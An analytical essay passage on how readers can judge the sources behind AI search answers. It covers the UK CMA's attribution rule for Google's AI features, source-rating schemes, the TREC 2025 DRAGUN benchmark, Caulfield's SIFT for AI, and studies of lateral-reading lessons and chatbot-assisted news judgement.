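On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which legally requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content "clearly, accurately" in its AI search features. Google must also give users a clear way to reach the original. The duty took effect on 3 December 2026 and applies to what people in the UK see. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the separate Gemini chatbot.

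The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the regulator's decision, says that attribution should let users test whether content is true and let publishers keep the value of their brands. Google must publicly explain how it attributes content and how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI features. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the explanation should cover how Google chooses which content to attribute, how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions and how publishers can identify mistakes.

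The word "accurately" may be the most useful part of the rule for readers. If an assistant takes Drowsewell's claim but links to a hospital, the attribution is wrong, however clear the link is. But a clear and correct link to Drowsewell would satisfy the rule, which doesn't require Google to say whether a source is reliable. The notice also lets Google consider "design aesthetics" and the wider user experience, which gives it some freedom over how prominent the links are. The CMA was not convinced that publishers needed a dedicated process for complaints about attribution.

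The notice also now requires Google to show publishers how often its AI search features display their content and how often people click on it. Dobler (2026), in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, advises website owners to check how much of their traffic comes from the UK, because the click data cover only users there. If enough publishers shared their figures, researchers could measure how often people open a cited source without recruiting a panel and tracking its browsing.

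### Disputes over ratings

Rating sources gives the rater power. Celadin and colleagues note that a substantial share of people distrust professional fact-checkers and may dismiss a warning or take it as a sign of political bias. NewsGuard calls its own ratings apolitical. When Aslett, Guess and colleagues ran their experiment, NewsGuard gave green shields to both CNN and Fox News, and red ones to both Gateway Pundit, on the right, and Daily Kos, on the left. Marking down sites on both sides makes a simple charge of partisanship harder to sustain, though it doesn't prove that the criteria are fair.

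NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in whether its ratings work. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said the field experiment showed that the ratings "can help the folks who need them most", and argued that technology companies should build them into their products. In its announcement, NewsGuard quoted the phrase "substantively meaningful increase" from the study's abstract but left out the words "suggestive evidence" just before it.

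Ratings by the public would avoid relying on a small group of experts. In the experiment by Celadin and colleagues, public ratings reduced people's willingness to share false headlines about half as much as fact-checkers' ratings did. The results did not depend significantly on participants' politics. Kim, Moravec and Dennis had less success with public ratings, which lowered belief when users had rated a source's articles but not when they had rated the source directly. People tend to distrust names they don't know, so a crowd may mark down a small specialist site for being obscure. Celadin and colleagues suggest leaving such sites unrated, and their finding about headlines without stars makes this less risky than it sounds.

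Unrated sites are a bigger problem for AI answers than for news feeds. In the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, the 100 most cited websites accounted for 57.1% of citations. The other 42.9% were spread over 7,366 sites, which averaged three or four citations each. A team of raters might never finish rating these less-cited sites, though it could cover the top 100 in months.

The benefit of warning labels depends on how many unreliable sources carry one. In the break-even example, readers reject 40% of unreliable claims in search results and 10% in AI answers, so the assistant has to remove a third of these claims for readers to do as well as they did with search. Suppose a label leads readers to reject another 30 of every 100 unreliable claims. If every unreliable source has a label, the assistant doesn't need to remove any. If only a fifth of them have one, readers reject another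 6 in 100, and the assistant still has to remove about 29%. These numbers are invented, but in audits Media Bias/Fact Check covers roughly a fifth of cited domains.

Rating a whole site is also unfair to its better pages, which is why Dias and colleagues warn that labelling sources could be counterproductive. A weak article can also carry the high rating of a respected newspaper. One solution is to rate each page. *SourceBench* (2026) sets out criteria for doing this automatically, with scores from 1 to 5 for a page's content and for details about its source. On accuracy, a plausible-sounding claim with no evidence or links gets a 3 and a fringe theory gets a 2.

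Automatic page ratings could cover the thousands of sites that human raters never will. But much of this scoring relies on vertical reading, which means judging a page by its own contents, and most of the historians who read the College of Pediatricians' website this way misjudged it. A publisher that knows the criteria can add references and adopt a calmer tone to raise its score. The scores for source details would be harder to fake if they used information about the publisher from other sites.

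Any reliability label is also safer on an assistant that checks its citations, because a green shield on a wrongly attributed claim would only make the error more convincing.

Some of these disputes would be easier to avoid if the label stated a fact instead of a score. "Published by a company that sells this product" would give readers a reason to doubt Drowsewell's claim without anyone rating the company's general honesty. The software could often find this from the page's shop button or footer. None of the experiments described here tested such a label, and it would miss organisations that conceal their interests, as minimumwage.com did.

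## Tools and teaching that help readers investigate a source

Finding out who backs a site like minimumwage.com requires lateral reading, which means leaving the site to see what other sources say about it. An assistant could do this for readers and report what it found. Readers could also learn to do it themselves, with an assistant or an ordinary search engine.

### A test of background reports

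The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of tests for search technology, tried the first approach in 2025. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, describe a competition for AI systems that help people judge a news article without telling them whether it is true. It worked like this:

1. The organisers chose 30 articles from 2019 to 2021, published by 28 outlets. Most were on controversial subjects or likely to make readers want more background.
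2. Three assessors researched each article separately on the open web, sometimes for several hours. They wrote questions that a careful reader should ask, with short answers and references, and one assessor merged the three sets into a rubric of up to ten questions.
3. Each question received a weight: 4 points for "have to know", 2 for "good to know" and 1 for "nice to know".
4. The competing systems wrote ten questions about each article, ranked by importance.
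5. They also wrote a 250-word report on each article, citing passages from a fixed collection of 11 million web documents. Teams could enter either task or both.
6. The assessors compared the questions and reports with the rubrics.

One article, from The Verge, reported that Epic Games was suing Apple. Its rubric included the question "What is The Verge?", marked "have to know". The three short answers were that it is a technology news site in New York owned by Vox Media, that it leans slightly left and has high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, and that it had failed no fact checks in the past five years.

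For each short answer, the assessor decides whether the report supports it (1 point), partly supports it (0.5), contradicts it (0) or doesn't address it (0). A question's score is the average of these values multiplied by the question's weight. The supportive score is the sum of the question scores divided by the total weight, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the example below, the labels are invented, and so are the weights and wording of the last two questions.

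| Rubric question | Weight | Labels for the short answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is The Verge? | 4 | supports, partial, none | 4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 2 |
| What is Epic Games? | 2 | supports, none | 2 × (1 + 0) / 2 = 1 |
| What commission does Apple charge? | 1 | contradicts | 0 |

This report earns 3 of 7 points, for a supportive score of 0.43. Its contradictory score, which counts only contradictions, is 1/7, or 0.14. A report that fully answered the question about The Verge and ignored the other two would score 0.57, because the weights give more credit for answering the most important questions.

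None of the systems came close to covering the rubrics. Perplexity's Deep Research tool, which the organisers included for comparison, produced the best set of questions. It scored 0.354, but its lead over the next four entries was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's deep research tool scored 0.231. The best reports, from the organisers' starter system, had an average supportive score of 0.230 and a contradictory score of 0.013. No entry's contradictory score was above 0.025.

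A follow-up paper by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, gives totals for all 840 reports. The reports' main problem was omission, since they did not address 86.4% of the rubric answers and contradicted only 0.8%. They supported 5.0% and partly supported 7.8%.

The low scores make the systems look somewhat worse than they were. A rubric contained 18.4 short answers on average, which leaves fewer than 14 words for each in a 250-word report. Some answers may not have been in the document collection, because the assessors had searched the live web. It is also unclear how much a skilled person could cover in 250 words. But length doesn't explain the low scores for questions. When the organisers combined the best matches from every system, the list covered most of the rubric for most articles and still fitted within ten questions. No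 single system picked enough of those questions.

Citing reputable sources does not ensure that a system tells readers what they most need to know about an article. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that filtered its evidence by domain rating and gave unrated sites a score of zero. The entry's reports had an average supportive score of only 0.078.

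The organisers have since built an automatic judge so that other teams can use the rubrics. It ranks the systems' reports in nearly the same order as the human assessors. It agreed with the assessors on 86.7% of individual answers, but a judge that always chose "none" would have agreed about as often.

The benchmark measures only the reports, and Alwasiak and colleagues say that user studies will be needed to find out whether people judge articles better after reading one. Some readers might skip the report, and others might take its presence as a sign that the article had passed a check. The format would also need to change for AI answers, because an answer that cites five pages would need 1,250 words of background. For Drowsewell, one sentence saying that the company sells the capsules would be enough.

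### Asking the assistant to look again

Mike Caulfield's methods rely on the reader to ask for this background. Caulfield created SIFT, a widely taught routine for checking online information: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, his draft version for AI, puts the evidence for a claim ahead of its source. He argues that people now come across many claims through influencers and short videos that name no source, and that investigating whoever passed on the claim is like asking a postman to defend a leaflet.

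The draft has four steps. The reader gives the claim to an assistant without worrying about the wording, then asks about the evidence. Next, the reader asks for sources that suit the task and for information about any unfamiliar ones. Finally, the reader opens the cited pages and checks that the assistant has represented them accurately.

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield demonstrates the second step with a social media post suggesting that Bowlero, a company that owns bowling alleys, was hurting bowling leagues. Google's AI Mode at first largely repeated the post's argument. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against it, the new answer included the company's side, with the claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, while a league brought in about $50,000 a year. But many of the citations were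 to Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the $60,000 figure before relying on it.

In other examples, a follow-up question corrects a mistake. In Teaching in Higher Ed's *Deep Background*, a podcast interview, Caulfield describes asking about a man who had supposedly voted for George Washington. The assistant accepted the story until he asked for the evidence on both sides. It then pointed out that the man had lived in Connecticut, which held no popular vote in 1789. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) discusses another of Caulfield's examples, a fake photograph that AI Mode usually identified as fake but occasionally accepted as real. When asked for evidence for and against the photograph being real, AI Mode began without taking a side and concluded that it was fake.

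Caulfield has also tested the method beyond examples like these, which could be lucky ones. While working with Google on teaching materials, he ran more than a thousand tests on AI Mode and scored them with a grading program he built. On average, almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer, even just asking what a person should know about the issue. Questions about evidence were the most useful for the kinds of checking he teaches.

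The test is encouraging, but Caulfield reports no scores, and he designed both the method and the grader. He also measured the quality of answers, not what readers concluded from them. The full four-step routine is even less certain, since Caulfield calls it a draft and says he wishes he had the resources to test it.

Caulfield has also written Deep Background, a prompt thousands of words long. According to his */projects/* page, it makes a model look for conflicting sources, sort the evidence and assess the sources, but leaves the conclusion to the researcher. He says in *SIFT for AI* that it can use up a free account's reasoning allowance in about two minutes. A one-line follow-up is more realistic for someone who can't sleep and wants to know about herbal capsules.

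That person might ask for the evidence for and against the claim that the extract works. A good answer would include the fact that the 17-minute figure came from 24 customers, but it might omit who ran the trial, so the reader would also need to take Caulfield's third step and ask what Drowsewell is. Putting evidence before sources works well when other people have studied the claim, but the source is the most important thing to know when the only evidence comes from the seller.

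Wineburg and Ziv say that the Digital Inquiry Group is experimenting with lessons on how to make a chatbot cite its sources. The group wants students to be sceptical of answers drawn from Reddit threads and random blog posts, and to direct the chatbot to sources with expertise in the subject. A student who did this could get an answer drawn from a hospital's page instead of Drowsewell's. However, this works only if the student knows that an expert source would be better and the chatbot chooses the experts correctly.

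### Trials of lateral reading lessons

The evidence for teaching people to investigate websites is better. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in an urban American school district. The researchers trained high school teachers, who then taught six one-hour lessons in lateral reading over three months, as part of a government course the district required.

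According to a summary of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, students whose classes included these lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. Ordinary teachers gave the lessons in a normal course, which makes the result more useful to other schools. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, which may still have been small.

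Breakstone's presentation, *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, gives some idea of how large the effect of the lessons might be. In one comparison, classes averaged 5.1 after taking the lessons. The same classes beforehand, and ordinary classes before and after, averaged between 2.0 and 2.9. We can't convert this difference into a standard effect size without knowing how much individual scores varied. The presentation also counts 14 studies of such teaching, with about 10,000 participants in six countries. Breakstone works for the Digital Inquiry Group, which develops the lessons.

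According to the Digital Inquiry Group's *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers*, University of Florida researchers gave eighth graders a much shorter program, a single 90-minute lesson that included lateral reading and using Wikipedia. The results suggested that the students became better at judging unfamiliar sites. Caulfield says that the most effective SIFT courses he has seen took about seven hours, with a lot of practice, and that two 45-minute sessions had good but weaker effects. He criticizes experiments that show people a diagram for a few minutes and then test them. A lack of training may help explain why Aslett and colleagues found that encouraging people to search online increased belief in false stories, since people can know that they should search without knowing what to search for.

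Other studies look at what happens during the lessons. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), published in the *American Educational Research Journal*, examines how students reason about sources and claims while learning lateral reading. *Conversations After Lateral Reading* analyses class discussions from four lessons in six high school classes to determine whether the classes talked mainly about the specific examples or about knowledge they could use again. The distinction matters because students who remember only that a PR firm runs minimumwage.com may not think to search for the organisation's name when they investigate another site.

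Classroom tests also can't show what students do at home, where they may skip checks they know they should make, as some did in the study by Hargittai and colleagues.

### Whether the skill carries over to AI answers

Lateral reading lessons usually start with a page that has a publisher. In a sample lesson from the district study's *Supplemental Materials*, the teacher first judges a website by its own contents, and groups of students then investigate who is behind it. They repeat the exercise with a social media post. A library guide from Kalamazoo College says that AI output, by contrast, has no author or publisher to look up, so readers should ask who can confirm the information instead of who is behind it.

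That is good advice for an answer without links. When there are links, readers can ask both questions, but they have more to do than on a single website because they have to choose which source to investigate, find out who runs it and check whether it says what the answer claims. A student who has learned only to look up who runs a site could miss a claim that the answer wrongly attributes to a reputable site.

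Teachers can already find lessons that cover some of this. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students use lateral reading to check a chatbot's claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson on checking AI answers and writing better prompts. In a 45-minute lesson from Common Sense, students use AI to look for sources and counterevidence, then compare its output with the original source. Lesson plans show what people are teaching but provide no evidence that it works.

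The Digital Inquiry Group's pilot study with ChatGPT doesn't settle the question either, because Wineburg and Ziv don't say whether the students had learned lateral reading. In a direct test, researchers would give the lessons to half of a group of classes, then ask all the students to judge AI answers, some with links to front groups and some with links that don't support the text. This would show whether the lessons raised r′, the chance that readers reject an unreliable claim in an AI answer.

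### Four weeks of judging news with AI

If an assistant does the checking, people may learn from watching it, or they may stop checking for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025). They recruited 105 adults from the US and the UK, and 67 of them completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks.

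In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and the fake ones were AI-generated. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that could search Google and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, participants judged the same items again, and finally they judged new items alone.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
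|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with before it, averaged over three sessions | +21.3 points |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |
| Alone after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The chatbot clearly helped people while they were using it, although the researchers had already removed six items that it got wrong. Participants didn't become better at judging news on their own. The 15.3-point fall suggests that they became worse, but it applies only to judgements made just after using the chatbot. The start-of-session results are a better measure of lasting skill, and their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

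The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either decline. Participants may have been more bored by the third session, but boredom alone doesn't explain well why accuracy after using the chatbot fell by about 13 points every two weeks for fake items and barely changed for real ones. Careless guessing would probably have lowered accuracy on both. Participants may have become less suspicious, or just more inclined to answer "real".

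The sample is smaller than it first appears. Rani and colleagues report 4,536 judgements, but 67 people judging four items in each of three phases and three sessions would produce only 2,412. The larger total may include other ratings. The statistical test behind the 15.3-point fall implies a sample of about 660 answers.

One participant's comments suggest how people might fail to learn. By week 4, this person said the chatbot had stressed the need to check several sources but had done the checking itself, "so I was fairly passive in this process". Another 18 people were sceptical of the chatbot at first but became more confident in it. Some said it had taught them to spot false information, though the group's results give little reason to believe that it had.

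The researchers suggest that chatbots should ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Their evidence is that people whose chatbot did this more often were better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (r = 0.29). However, these people had been better before using the chatbot in each session too (r = 0.46), so more skilled participants may have prompted more of these questions. The researchers also tested many conversational habits, so a few would probably have looked helpful by chance.

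An earlier experiment from the same lab had a less worrying result. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 participants' accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with AI help and returned to 60% on new items without it. Together, the two studies are good evidence that talking to a persuasive chatbot doesn't teach people to judge news on their own, but weak evidence that it makes them worse at it.

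Neither study taught participants how to investigate a publisher, so they don't show that Caulfield's classroom methods would also fail. In one of his exercises, students ask AI Mode about a study said to show that chocolate improves memory. They follow the links to the original paper and find that its highlights mention flavanols, not chocolate. They then ask for a table of evidence and rebuttals, and discuss which evidence they find convincing. Caulfield argues that students couldn't have come up with these points alone and still have to evaluate them. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that AI does the thinking for them, but only a test without the assistant would show whether they had learned to do that thinking themselves.

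### Can an assistant check its own sources?

Asking an assistant to check its own sources seems circular, because if it accepted the Drowsewell page the first time, the same model with the same search tools may accept it again. A second check helps little if it repeats the mistakes of the first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 100 sources an assistant relies on are unreliable. A second check that catches 9 of them lets only 1 through, but one that repeats the original mistake in 7 cases lets 7 through, and the reader is probably more confident in those 7 than before.

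A follow-up question may still help. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, models handled a bad statistic far better on its own than among several sources, and a follow-up about one source gives the model the task it did well. Caulfield's tests also suggest that a second question improves the answer, as long as the question doesn't lean towards the conclusion the reader wants.

People seldom open the cited sources, so the realistic alternative to checking with an assistant is often not checking at all. Searching for information about a source also takes skill, and Caulfield says many people freeze when they have to think of search terms. With an assistant, they can paste in the whole claim instead.

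The circularity matters less when readers ask for something they can check elsewhere. A reader who asks "Is this source reliable?" has to take the assistant's verdict on trust, but one who asks "Who owns Drowsewell, and which page says so?" gets an answer and a link, and can open the link to check the answer without relying on the assistant. Caulfield makes this check the last step of his draft, with the instruction "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM."

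How well this works depends on what other people have written. An assistant asked about the American College of Pediatricians could find the same accounts of its history that the fact checkers found. Drowsewell's own website may be the only source of information about Drowsewell, but a link to it would at least let the reader see the shop button. A new front group that hides its backers is harder to investigate. If no journalist or researcher has exposed it, the assistant and an ordinary search will both return the group's description of itself.
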